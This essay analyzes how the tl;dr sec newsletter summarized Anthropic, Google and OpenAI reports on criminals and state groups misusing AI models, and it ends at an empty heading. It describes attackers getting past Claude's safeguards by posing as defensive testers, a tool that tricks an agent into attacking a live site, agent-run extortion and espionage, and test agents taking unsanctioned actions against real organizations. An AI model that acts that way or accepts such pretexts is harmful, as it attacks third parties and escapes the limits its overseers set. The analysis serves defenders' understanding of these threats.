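# Clint Gibler's tl;dr sec on AI labs' reports of malicious use

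## The newsletter, its author and the reports it covers

Clint Gibler is a computer security researcher who writes tl;dr sec, a free weekly newsletter that summarizes other people's security research and adds his own short remarks. Much of its recent material is about artificial intelligence, and some of that comes from misuse reports, in which an AI developer or its threat intelligence team publicly describes people using AI models for harm and what the company did about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a series of these. The reports describe threat actors, the security industry's term for people or groups, criminal or state-backed, that carry out or prepare attacks.

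Misuse reports bear on a dispute about how much AI-enabled attacking already happens and how much is still hypothetical. Researchers often show that a model can carry out an attack. In issue #331 of tl;dr sec, *How Adversaries Use AI, Skill Issues, Using IDEs for C2*, Gibler summarized a test by Adan Alvarez, who gave the coding agent Claude Code a leaked cloud key in a practice environment. In 7 of 12 runs, the agent got from the key to the stolen data in about a minute, with no real victim. The same issue summarized a Google report on hackers with real targets, which is evidence of actual use rather than capability.

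### From Semgrep to OpenAI

Gibler has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Davis, and was a research director at the consultancy NCC Group before he joined Semgrep, according to his speaker biography for BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. Semgrep is a startup that makes static analysis tools, which look for flaws in source code without running it. In 2025, tl;dr sec's *Authors* page still listed him as Semgrep's Head of Security Research.

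He wrote the newsletter alongside that job. In issue #300, *Security Headcount Ratios + Hiring Plan, MCP Security, Compliance*, he said he had spent 10 to 20 hours on each issue for about six years, and that one of his favorite parts was giving credit to people who do good work. Gibler's *Newsletter* page, which lists issues up to 12 November 2026, gives the readership as more than 90,000 security professionals. This figure is self-reported and rounded, since the Authors page gave the same number in 2025. Subscribers range from engineers and analysts to heads of security and company founders, so they include people who decide what their organizations defend against.

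In June 2026 Gibler announced in issue #332 of tl;dr sec, *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, that he had joined OpenAI "to lead their Cyber efforts". He explained that a recruiter had approached him and that several future colleagues had told him, unprompted, that they felt a moral responsibility to help secure the world's software as models improve. In August, CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) introduced him at the Black Hat security conference as OpenAI's Cyber Lead. He told the audience there that OpenAI aimed to give defenders as much help as possible and attackers as little as possible.

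Gibler therefore works for one of the three companies whose misuse reports he summarizes, and competes with the other two. In #332 he promised to keep including "high quality content from Anthropic". This extends a rule from the newsletter's earlier days, when he wrote in tl;dr sec's *On Accepting Sponsors* that he would include good work by his employer's competitors. In issue #340, *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, he added that his offhand remarks do not represent official OpenAI policy.

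Gibler gave no start date for his job at OpenAI, so it is unclear when the conflict of interest began. In #332 he was already writing "from the inside" and said that work had kept him from finishing a longer post about the move. In #340, from early August, he had been at OpenAI for "a few months now", which suggests he started in May or the first days of June. He may therefore have already worked there when he wrote issue #330 of tl;dr sec, *AWS Pathfinding Labs, Running Codex Safely at OpenAI, Glasswing Updates*, and issue #331, in which he covers Google's report but doesn't mention a new job. It seems prudent to read both issues as if he had already moved.

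There is some evidence that he has kept the promise since then. In September he put Anthropic's threat intelligence report in the title of issue #346. His comparisons between the labs call for more care. In tl;dr sec #340 he commented on tests in which a British government institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organizations, 17 by an Anthropic model and 2 by an OpenAI model. He wrote "17 actions vs 2" with a watching-eyes emoji. He also noted that the earliest of three further incidents, which Anthropic had disclosed itself, were three to four months old, and wondered whether anyone would have discovered them if OpenAI had not published first. The numbers and dates are accurate, but both remarks favor his employer.

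Gibler's two roles also overlap in the opening note of each issue. A week after the announcement, in issue #333 of tl;dr sec, *Perplexity's Bumblebee, Evading Cloud Logging, AI Vuln Hunting Spec*, he used the note to invite readers to a live session on Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders. He had written about Semgrep in the same space for years before he took the job, but Semgrep, unlike OpenAI, was not publishing reports on the misuse of its own AI models.

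### How an item comes together

An issue consists mostly of items. Each item has a linked title, a summary of the linked work and sometimes a comment by Gibler, which usually follows a light-bulb symbol.

Gibler explained how he chooses material in tl;dr sec's post on sponsors. He looks for technical merit and usefulness to people who work in security, and generally avoids the latest breaches and newly announced software flaws. He includes a misuse report when it teaches defenders something, and does not try to keep a complete record of attacks. A report may be missing only because of limited space or competition from other items that week.

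Gibler puts each item under a heading. "Blue Team" covers defenders' work, "Red Team" covers the techniques of people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and "AI + Security" covers much of the remaining material about models. Misuse reports can appear under different headings, so anyone who follows only "AI + Security" will miss some of them. Gibler put Google's report under "Blue Team" in #331 and an Anthropic study of banned accounts under "AI + Security" a week later.

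The summary restates the source's claims, largely in the source's own terms. The Google item, for example, opens by naming the publisher, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), and then describes a discovery that GTIG counts as a first. Attackers had a zero-day that GTIG "believes was developed with AI". (A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it when attackers find or use it.) By the end of the item, the summary no longer attributes its claims, so a sentence about a "maturing ecosystem" around AI tools could be GTIG's conclusion or Gibler's gloss on it. Gibler's comment follows, marked by the light bulb. He praises the post as "excellently detailed" and says it covers more than he has room for, but he does not say whether he finds the zero-day claim convincing.

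The Anthropic item in tl;dr sec #332 has the same gap. According to the summary, Anthropic wants changes to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use to classify incidents. In his comment, Gibler calls the study "really cool" and valuable to the community but doesn't address the proposal. Quoting either summary as his opinion would attribute to him a position he didn't take.

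Gibler's praise needs some discounting because the newsletter's stated values include kindness and cheering for other people's work, and he says he does not tear companies down. His comments are warm almost by default, and his silence about a weak point does not mean he agrees with it. The doubts he raises are more informative. In #330, for example, he pointed out that Anthropic's headline count of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities appeared to be the model's own tally, and that people had not yet checked most of it.

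Advertising in tl;dr sec also needs to be distinguished from Gibler's own writing. Under the newsletter's sponsorship terms, paid text appears only in a marked section, sponsors have no influence over the rest, and an unfavorable article about a sponsor may run in the same issue. However, Gibler often adds a friendly line beneath the advertisement. In #331, the claim "The AI-attack era has arrived" comes from a sponsor, the security company runZero, and Gibler writes below it that he has heard great things about the firm. A search of the newsletter for strong claims about AI attacks will turn up paid statements like this one.

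### How a company produces a misuse report

The three series differ in scope. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports describe misuse of its Claude models. GTIG's AI Threat Tracker covers misuse of Google's Gemini and other AI tools, as well as attacks on AI systems. OpenAI's series consists of case studies and had been running for two years when the company released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in February 2026. Much of #340 covered a different kind of report, in which labs described their own agents breaking into outside systems during tests, with no threat actor involved.

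A provider runs its models on servers it controls, so every prompt and answer passes through them. An investigation usually starts when automated classifiers flag an account's conversations for signs of harm, or when another company or a victim sends a tip. Investigators then read the account's history, look for other accounts that share its payment details or network addresses, and work out what the person was trying to do. They may sort the activity by ATT&CK technique so that other teams can compare it with their own incidents.

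How much of an attack an AI lab can see depends on how the attacker used the model. If someone asks a chatbot for a malicious script and runs it elsewhere, the lab can't see what happens next. In agentic use, the model runs tools and takes successive steps itself, using scaffolding, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions for a long task. The result of each command goes back to the model for use in the next step, so the lab's logs can cover much of the break-in.

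Attribution, or deciding who was behind the accounts, is the least certain stage. Investigators compare targets, tools, language and servers with those of known groups, and often can identify only a country. Labels such as "Russia-nexus", which appears in the Google item, indicate a link to a state without naming an agency.

The provider also bans the accounts, sometimes before the investigation is over, and may retrain its classifiers to catch the same pattern. It can share indicators of compromise with other companies and the authorities. These are technical traces, such as file hashes or addresses, that defenders use to check whether someone has attacked them. Finally, the provider publishes some cases. OpenAI says it publishes to help industry and wider society identify and avoid such threats.

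### What the reports can and cannot establish

A misuse report can establish that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, and it can show the order of the attacker's requests and where the model refused. Hardly anyone outside the company has access to that record. Such reports are about the best evidence there is of actual rather than hypothetical attacks.

Still, this evidence is partial. A provider mainly sees the use of its own models, and OpenAI notes that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different points in an operation, so one company may see only part of it. No provider can observe the use of models that people run on their own hardware, and these models can do serious work. In an experiment Gibler summarized in #332, John McIntosh used two of them to rediscover a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that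 Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Google is somewhat better placed than a company that relies only on its own logs. Its report in #331 includes an Android backdoor that another security firm, ESET, identified first.

An account is also a poor guide to who is using it. Issue #331 covers a decoy AI server that received 113,000 requests in a month, 23 percent of them aimed at its AI software. Many of the intruders were trying to route their own calls to Anthropic's models through it. When this works on a real server, the calls appear to the provider to come from the server's owner.

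Intent is even harder to infer from a log, because professional testers send much the same commands as criminals. tl;dr sec #330 covered scopeshift, a tool by Eduard Agavriloae that makes a live website look to an AI agent like a test copy on the user's own machine and answers yes to every question about permission. Claude Opus 4.7 was deceived into sending seven attack attempts to the real site, though adding a one-paragraph safety instruction made it refuse. Gibler asked how a model, or the lab behind it, can know that a user's testing is authorized when the user controls everything the model sees. He did not know how to solve this and called it concerning. Providers face the same problem when deciding whom to ban, and will presumably ban some legitimate testers and miss some criminals.

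The Anthropic study in #332 covers 832 accounts that the company banned over one year. That is a large number of cases for this literature, but it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so nobody can derive from it how many escaped notice or what share of all attacks involved AI. Case studies are even weaker evidence of frequency, since companies pick them for being instructive or striking. Nor can anyone tell from the logs what an attacker would have managed without the model.

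The company publishing a misuse report also has a product to sell. Reporting a dangerous attack advertises the model's power, and reporting a ban advertises the company's vigilance. But publishing also means admitting that criminals found the product useful, so the incentives do not all favor exaggeration. In #330, Gibler called Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws in important software, "very effective bizdev and marketing", and in the same comment called the spending on open-source security awesome. He was discussing vulnerability research, but misuse reports also mix public service with marketing, including those from the company he now works for.

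## How tl;dr sec presented Anthropic's reports

Anthropic published threat intelligence reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. In between, it also analyzed a year's worth of accounts it had banned. From August 2025 on, these publications describe how some attackers went from only asking Claude for code to letting it carry out much of a break-in. Gibler highlighted this change in his comment on the August report, before Anthropic made it the main theme of its November espionage report and its study of banned accounts.

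### August 2025: extortion with Claude Code

The August report collects several cases. In the best known, a criminal used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and demand money. Anthropic (2025) counted 17 targets and put some ransom demands above $500,000. Other cases involved North Korean IT workers and ransomware written with AI. A section on fraud adds four more: a tool for sorting stolen data and profiling its victims, a shop for stolen payment cards, a chatbot for romance scams, and services that create fake identities.

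Gibler summarized the report in issue #295 of tl;dr sec, *AI Code Analysis, AWS Detection Engineering, Anthropic Threat Intel Report*, as the last item under "AI + Security", covering three of its cases. He wrote that in the extortion campaign, Claude Code automated the reconnaissance, collected victims' credentials and got into their networks. The attacker also let it make tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands to put psychological pressure on each victim. He explained that North Koreans who can neither code nor speak English can now pass technical interviews and keep the jobs, whereas the regime used to be limited by how many workers it could train. The third case was ransomware-as-a-service, in which a developer supplies the malicious program and other criminals use it. AI had generated the code, including features to evade detection and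 stop victims from recovering their files.

Gibler's item omitted the report's count of 17 targeted organizations and the size of the demands, so his readers learned how the attacker worked but not on what scale. The count would have shown them that the attacker used the method repeatedly, though 17 targets are far too few to show that it was common among criminals. The size of a demand, such as $500,000, would have shown what the attacker hoped to get, which may be very different from what any victim paid.

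Gibler's list also omits the report's entire fraud section. He introduced the list with "including", so he didn't present it as complete, and the omission makes sense for an audience of security engineers, who defend networks more often than they deal with romance scams. Still, someone who knew the report only from #295 would think Claude was misused mainly for hacking.

As in the Google item in #331, tl;dr sec dropped the attribution partway through, which made some claims sound firmer. One was that training capacity had been a major bottleneck for North Korea, a judgement about the inner workings of a very closed state. Anthropic may well be right, but it can observe what the workers ask Claude to do much more directly than how the regime trains them.

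In his comment, Gibler singled out the extortion case. He called it "pretty neat" that the attacker had used Claude Code as a "command center" to execute attacks, rather than just to generate code. He referred readers to the report for details. He had also linked an interview with Jacob Klein and Alex Moix, who work on these investigations at Anthropic.

The distinction matters because when a model only writes code, a person still has to run it, read the errors and decide what to try next, so their time and skill limit the attack's speed. An agent that runs the commands and reads the results takes over much of this work, so one person can attack more organizations and use techniques they would have struggled to use alone. Gibler's "neat" expresses a security researcher's interest in a technique, though, and he did not estimate how many attackers were working this way or how worried defenders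 should be.

Issue #295 also covered CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, of which the best agent at the time triggered only 17.85 percent. It included a study by Gibler and two Semgrep colleagues, who found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could identify real flaws in 11 open-source web applications, but that the same prompt could give completely different results from one run to the next. The extortion campaign suggests that criminals could rely on agents despite these weaknesses, probably because a break-in that uses stolen credentials doesn't require a model to be good at finding new flaws.

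### November 2025: an espionage campaign without indicators

Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described suspicious activity that Anthropic had detected in mid-September. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Campus Technology reported in *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) that the group targeted roughly thirty organizations and breached a small number of them. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, listed large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

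People chose the targets and got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude then did most of the reconnaissance, break-ins and data collection. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

That percentage drew criticism almost immediately. The security podcast Risky Business called its episode *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*, using the industry shorthand for a skilled and persistent group, often state-backed. But its show notes linked to an Ars Technica article in which researchers questioned the claim of 90 percent autonomy, and to a CyberScoop article about how much human work the campaign had still required. The estimate and the account of extensive human work can both be right, because the estimate is a share of the work done during the attacks. People can leave most of that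 work to a model after putting a great deal of effort into selecting targets and building the scaffolding. Anthropic wrote that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, and that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

A second criticism, from the security blog mbgsec (2025), was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, code snippets or network captures (recordings of traffic that other analysts can examine). mbgsec considered the report more useful to attackers than to defenders, because it still described the attackers' approach well enough for any capable hacker to copy it.

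The same post cast doubt on the attribution. State hackers usually want to keep their methods secret and working for a long time, but this operation was noisy, and it ran through an American company's model even though a Chinese group would have had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) argues that AI brings speed and scale to groups that care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden, while Western governments will probably stick to slow and quiet methods. This would explain the noise but not the choice of Claude, although the group may simply have found it the best tool available.

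Whether indicators would have helped is also debatable. In the comments under Bruce Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a post by another critic, djnn, who had apparently wanted traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. A reader called KC replied by pointing to Anthropic's description of the operation's tools, which were mostly open source. This is a reasonable point about detection. Indicators work best when they identify something specific to one attacker, such as custom malware, and an alarm for a common testing tool will also go off for legitimate testers.

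But the critics seem to be right about verification, because indicators also let outsiders check a claim. With the attackers' server addresses, for example, another security company could have searched its own records for the same group and supported or challenged the attribution. The widespread use of open-source tools doesn't remove this benefit. Anthropic notified affected parties privately, which helps the organizations it knew about but leaves everyone else unable to find out whether they were also attacked.

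Issue #307 of tl;dr sec, dated 4 December 2025, has no item on GTG-1002. The issue came out three weeks after the report, when the story was no longer new, so the omission is not evidence of what Gibler thought of the campaign or the criticism.

Gibler did write about indicators in that issue, when he covered Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that had spread through about 700 JavaScript packages. He listed nine other security companies that had published on it and noted that one of them, Datadog, offered a file of indicators. He then complained that so many overlapping posts about one event felt more like marketing than new information, though he allowed that some teams might have found indicators that others had missed. He evidently considers new indicators a good reason to publish. It would be a stretch to infer a judgment of Anthropic from this, because many companies could examine the worm's public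 packages, while only Anthropic had the logs of what GTG-1002 did with Claude.

Gibler sometimes noticed gaps in Anthropic's publications. #307 includes a study in which Anthropic researchers and collaborators had models attack smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, in simulation. Among 2,849 recently deployed contracts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two unknown flaws and produced attacks worth $3,694. The study said that running GPT-5 cost $3,476, but Gibler saw no figure for Anthropic's own model and assumed, with a thinking-face emoji, that it had cost more.

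He was also friendly with people at the company. In the opening note of #307, he mentioned that he had eaten lunch at Anthropic with a friend the day before. This was about half a year before he announced his move to OpenAI, so any bias in his 2025 coverage may well have favored Anthropic.

### The 832 banned accounts

By June 2026 Anthropic had moved from single cases to a larger sample. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it wrote a summary of each account's activity. Its analysts then matched the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK. According to tl;dr sec #332, they found 13,873 malicious actions across 482 techniques, or nearly 17 actions per account. They also developed the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) to rate how much of a threat each actor posed.

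The main finding was that the highest-risk actors were set apart by agentic scaffolding that let Claude carry out whole attacks in sequence, not by technical sophistication or the number of techniques they used. Gibler's summary includes one example, in which an actor connected Claude Code to other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving a model access to outside software. Claude then went from reconnaissance to stealing data on its own.

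This is also why Anthropic wants to expand ATT&CK. The catalogue records what an attacker did, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine, but not who decided on the next step. Two break-ins can therefore have identical entries even if a person typed every command in one and a model made the decisions in the other. Anthropic proposed that ATT&CK cover this kind of orchestration and a model's decisions to change direction during an attack. It also updated the classifiers it uses to find its highest-risk users.

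Gibler did not say how common each kind of misuse was. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya reported that 67.3 percent of the accounts (about 560 of the 832) had used AI to write malware. The most common misuse was therefore close to what Gibler had called "just generating code" the year before. His summary concentrates on the most dangerous actors, so readers could easily mistake them for typical ones.

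The main finding also calls for caution. ARiES is Anthropic's own measure, and Gibler does not explain in his item what goes into it. If the score gives points for autonomous operation, actors who used scaffolding would rank as high-risk partly by definition. The sample also covers the period of the extortion and espionage campaigns and presumably includes accounts from both. If it does, the study is a broader look at some of the same evidence rather than independent confirmation of it.

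Gibler praised the study as context on how threat actors use AI, but most of the rest of his comment was about his relationship with Anthropic. He had just announced his new job, and he wrote that he had many kind and very competent friends at Anthropic and that the world was better off with many companies working to make it safer. This was gracious toward a competitor, but it told readers little about the strengths and weaknesses of the research.

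His comment on the preceding item, about John McIntosh's experiment with two locally run models, was more analytical. In the experiment, an extra filtering step had cut false alarms from 30 to 5 without a change of model. Gibler observed that AI labs like to argue that the model is all you need, while security vendors argue that everything depends on the scaffolding. He believes the model, prompts, scaffolding and money spent all matter.

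Gibler did not connect Anthropic's finding about attackers to the argument about scaffolding. The finding can't settle that argument, though it may seem to support the scaffolding side, because everyone in the sample was using Claude. With differences between models largely removed, differences in how people set up their tools were bound to stand out. An attacker with excellent scaffolding and a much weaker model would not appear in the data.

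### September 2026: seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is much broader than the espionage report and, according to Maier's *AI in the Crosshairs* (2026), spans seven areas: cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission.

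The report may also partly address the complaint about missing evidence. According to Maier, Anthropic supplied indicators of compromise for each case. If so, this is a clear change from the espionage report that mbgsec criticized, and other companies can look for the same traces in their own data. Indicators are probably more useful in some of the seven areas than in others. An attack on a network leaves addresses and files behind, while a conversation about biology may leave nothing outside Anthropic's own logs. Maier also thought the report showed the limits of what a company can learn from threat intelligence it generates itself.

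Gibler featured the report in issue #346, on 17 September. He listed it in the issue's title, between a question about whether AI can do novel security research and an item on engineering standards at Cloudflare. He described it in the subtitle as a "pretty crazy report about how threat actors were abusing Claude". That is stronger than the "pretty neat" he used in August 2025, though a subtitle is meant to get people to open the newsletter.

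By then Anthropic competed with Gibler's employer. The research he recommended was about criminals and spies abusing Anthropic's product, so the attention did not purely benefit Anthropic.

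## How tl;dr sec presented Google's and OpenAI's reports

Gibler gave Google's May 2026 report the most prominent place in tl;dr sec #331. He put it first in the issue's title and called it a "deep dive" in the subtitle. His item on the report has two dense paragraphs and a two-sentence comment praising its detail. He placed the item under "Blue Team", right after a post on using a coding agent to write a detection rule for a Linux flaw, which presented the report as material for defenders.

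### A zero-day and the evidence for AI

The item begins with the zero-day that GTIG believes attackers developed with AI. It let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, several well-known criminal actors had planned together to use it against many targets at once.

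The exploit was a Python script with explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial, textbook formatting and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. From this, GTIG concluded with high confidence that the attackers had used AI both to find the flaw and to develop the exploit.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is better than the evidence that a model found the flaw. The script's style suggests a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. GTIG's case that a model found the flaw rests mostly on the kind of flaw it was. The developer had written a fixed exception into the program that contradicted its own two-factor rule. Conventional tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, whereas a model can detect from the code that the exception defeats the rule's purpose.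 That makes discovery by AI plausible, though hardly certain.

Gibler kept GTIG's "believes" but left out some facts that make the case look smaller. The bypass is useful only to an attacker who already has a valid username and password. GTIG also wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and Google repeated the hedge in a short statement about the report. Gibler wrote more firmly that the attack was "disrupted before mass exploitation", although GTIG does say elsewhere in the report that it disrupted the activity.

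He also omitted GTIG's view that the attackers probably did not use Gemini. The item goes on to describe malware that does use Gemini, so a reader could easily assume that Google's own logs showed the attackers developing the zero-day. If GTIG is right, Google had no such logs, and the report's most striking claim lacks the kind of evidence that makes misuse reports valuable. GTIG doesn't name the model it suspects or the affected tool, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Google has an interest in clearing Gemini, but it is also best placed to know whether the attackers used it.

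### State-backed research and malware that calls a model

Gibler covers vulnerability research by Chinese and North Korean actors in a single clause, saying they run "their own AI-augmented vuln research workflows". GTIG's examples vary widely in sophistication. One group, UNC2814, simply told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a story about auditing a router. Other actors experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The cases are meant to help the model approach new code more like an experienced analyst.

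The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. This may be more useful to an attacker than finding a zero-day, since many organizations are slow to install fixes and a large stock of working exploits provides more ways in. GTIG doesn't connect any of this research to a particular break-in.

The item then describes two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organizations. Before the attack began, a model had generated filler code to hide the purpose of both. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places only to look harmless.

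PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, depends on Gemini while it runs. It converts the screen's contents into text and sends them to Gemini with a goal that its operators can change. Gemini returns an action and a screen position, and the malware taps or swipes there. The malware can also put an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that the victim's taps do nothing.

Gibler's wording distinguishes the two kinds correctly, though he doesn't explain why the difference matters to defenders. A provider can cut PROMPTSPY off by disabling the account it uses to reach the model, until the operators remotely supply a new key, but nobody can withdraw filler code already inside a program. The item also doesn't mention that Google had disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no infected apps in its official store. GTIG gives no number of victims, so the case shows that such malware exists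 but not that many people have encountered it.

### AI as a target

The second paragraph of the item is mostly about attacks on AI software rather than attacks that use AI. A criminal group called TeamPCP planted a program for stealing credentials in several popular code projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from different companies. GTIG doesn't describe TeamPCP as using AI to do this, so this case in #331 isn't evidence of AI-enabled attacks.

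GTIG covers "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target" under separate headings, but Gibler partly merges them. After describing TeamPCP, he writes that "they're also industrializing LLM access" through software that pools accounts. GTIG attributes this to other actors, and ties both tools Gibler names to UNC5673, a China-linked group that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. By "they" Gibler presumably meant threat actors in general, but readers can easily take the sentence as a claim about TeamPCP.

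Account pooling also makes misuse reports harder to interpret, because the number of banned accounts no longer matches the number of attackers. Gibler mentions the tools but not this problem.

Gibler's closing sentence describes a "maturing ecosystem" whose connecting software attackers now target. He combined two separate points from GTIG's report. GTIG describes an emerging ecosystem of tools for getting access to models, and elsewhere warns that the software around AI systems can be vulnerable. His reading is reasonable, but GTIG did not draw that conclusion itself.

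### The missing agents and the ordinary majority

tl;dr sec's most surprising omission is agentic use. GTIG describes a suspected Chinese actor that deployed two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike stored what it learned about the targets and used it to choose its next tool, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. Similar agentic use had impressed Gibler in Anthropic's extortion case the previous August. GTIG doesn't say whether the actor breached either target.

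He also left out GTIG's statement that threat actors most often use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Propagandists in several countries used AI to write and translate, but GTIG found that none of this had given them breakthrough capabilities. It makes sense for a short item to focus on what is new, and Gibler said that he had left things out. Still, most of the missing qualifications would have made AI misuse look more ordinary, so someone who read only #331 would probably be more alarmed than someone who read the report.

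### How GTIG's conclusion changed

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) concluded that AI was making threat actors more productive but not giving them novel capabilities. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, announced a "new operational phase" in which adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Some of this malware could change its behavior while running.

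On the same day, Google (2025) published a short statement with milder wording that described adversaries as only "experimenting" with such operations. The milder wording has held up better. In May 2026, GTIG called PROMPTFLUX, a malware family from its earlier reporting that used Gemini to generate code, notable for its "experimentation".

The next edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) from 12 February, was closer in tone to the first. It described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, and referred to "early indicators" and proofs of concept. Google's accompanying statement (2026) said the company had not seen advanced state-backed groups attack frontier models directly, but had often stopped private companies from trying to extract its models. It treats such attempts as corporate espionage.

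By May, GTIG was writing of "industrial-scale" use, and its headlines grew steadily bolder after that. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. In *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported that hackers were using agents to automate stages of an attack and collect credentials with less human direction. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, emphasized how this helps weaker attackers. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, begins with threat actors deploying frameworks of several cooperating agents.

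GTIG moved unevenly from skepticism to alarm. It announced a new phase in November 2025, returned to productivity gains three months later, and then settled on autonomy as its theme. This later emphasis agrees with Anthropic's finding that scaffolding set apart the most dangerous users among its banned accounts. The agreement lends that finding some support because GTIG draws on different evidence, including the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins at victims' organizations.

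Commercial motives are also easier to see in the later material. On the day of the November report, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted a security product that runs on Gemini. About six months earlier, runZero's advertisement in #331 had used nearly the same sentence. GTIG's findings may still be sound, but talk of a new era deserves less trust than the individual cases.

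### Matching items in other issues

The May report is the only one in GTIG's series for which a tl;dr sec item has been found. Issue #265, whose title begins *Google's Secure-by-Design Web Framework*, appeared around the time of the January 2025 report but has no item on it. Gibler instead summarized an experiment with 101 participants, in which fully automated AI phishing emails persuaded 54 percent of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for generic ones. The researchers estimated that AI could raise phishing profits up to fiftyfold by cutting costs. GTIG had found a mere productivity gain that month, and the experiment suggests how harmful such a gain could be.

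Two issues later, in tl;dr sec's *China on the NSA, Passkeys, Prioritizing CVEs with AI*, Gibler again had no full item on Google's series. He gave two paragraphs to Lina Lau's study of Chinese reports on hacking by the US National Security Agency, including how their authors used working hours and American holidays to identify the attackers. So he was willing to cover threat intelligence when it included an explanation of its methods.

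Issue #304 of tl;dr sec, *OpenAI & DeepMind's AI Security Agents, OSS Malware Database*, was published in early November 2025, so close to GTIG's report that Gibler may have finished it before the report came out. It covered Google and OpenAI as makers of defensive tools. Gibler summarized Google's CodeMender, which had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and OpenAI's Aardvark, which looks for flaws in code and tests whether an attacker could exploit them. His comment on Aardvark was more probing than his later one on GTIG's report. He asked whether the tool worked better in some programming languages than others, and whether it used static analysis or relied on the model alone.

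Gibler mentioned Anthropic's September 2026 report in the title of #346, but he didn't mention GTIG's in any issue title that month. On 12 November, four days before GTIG released its latest tracker, he led #354 with ARTEX, a hacking framework that GTIG has also written about. That item may draw on GTIG's work, though he names no source in the title or subtitle. Each title covers only about three items, and about ninety issues appeared between #265 and #354, so he may well have covered Google's reports in shorter items.

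### OpenAI's reports

Issues #265, #267, #304 and #331 contain no full item on OpenAI's misuse reports, and the titles from August to November 2026 don't mention one either. Those titles did feature OpenAI's account of an incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face twice, and its discovery of 948 flaws in Linux once. Gibler worked at OpenAI by then, but three of the four issues are from 2025, so his job cannot explain why those three lack a full item on the reports.

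The reports have made much the same point since the series began. In February 2024, OpenAI concluded that its models gave state-backed hackers only limited help beyond what they could already get from non-AI tools. In October 2025, it still found threat actors using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive capabilities from its models.

One example is a case that OpenAI called ScopeCreep in its June 2025 report. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to debug and improve Windows malware a little at a time, and moved to a new account after each conversation. The malware reached victims inside a fake copy of a tool for video game players. Criminals have long hidden malware in downloads that people want, and ChatGPT helped only with the programming.

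This is close to GTIG's position in January 2025, and OpenAI kept to it longer. The two companies may have seen different attackers, and GTIG also uses evidence outside its own models' logs, as it did with the zero-day in #331.

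## What Gibler says about actual and hypothetical attacks

In tl;dr sec, Gibler covers four kinds of evidence: AI labs' misuse reports, reports of AI-enabled attacks from security companies that don't make AI models, experiments by researchers, and accidents in which a lab's agent broke into outside systems during a test. The security companies sometimes publish after recovering the attackers' own files. The four kinds support quite different conclusions, but Gibler doesn't sort his items by kind. He has put Anthropic's study of banned accounts, a laboratory worm and the testing accidents under the heading "AI + Security", so readers have to work out for themselves whether an item involves real criminals.

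### Attacks that outsiders documented

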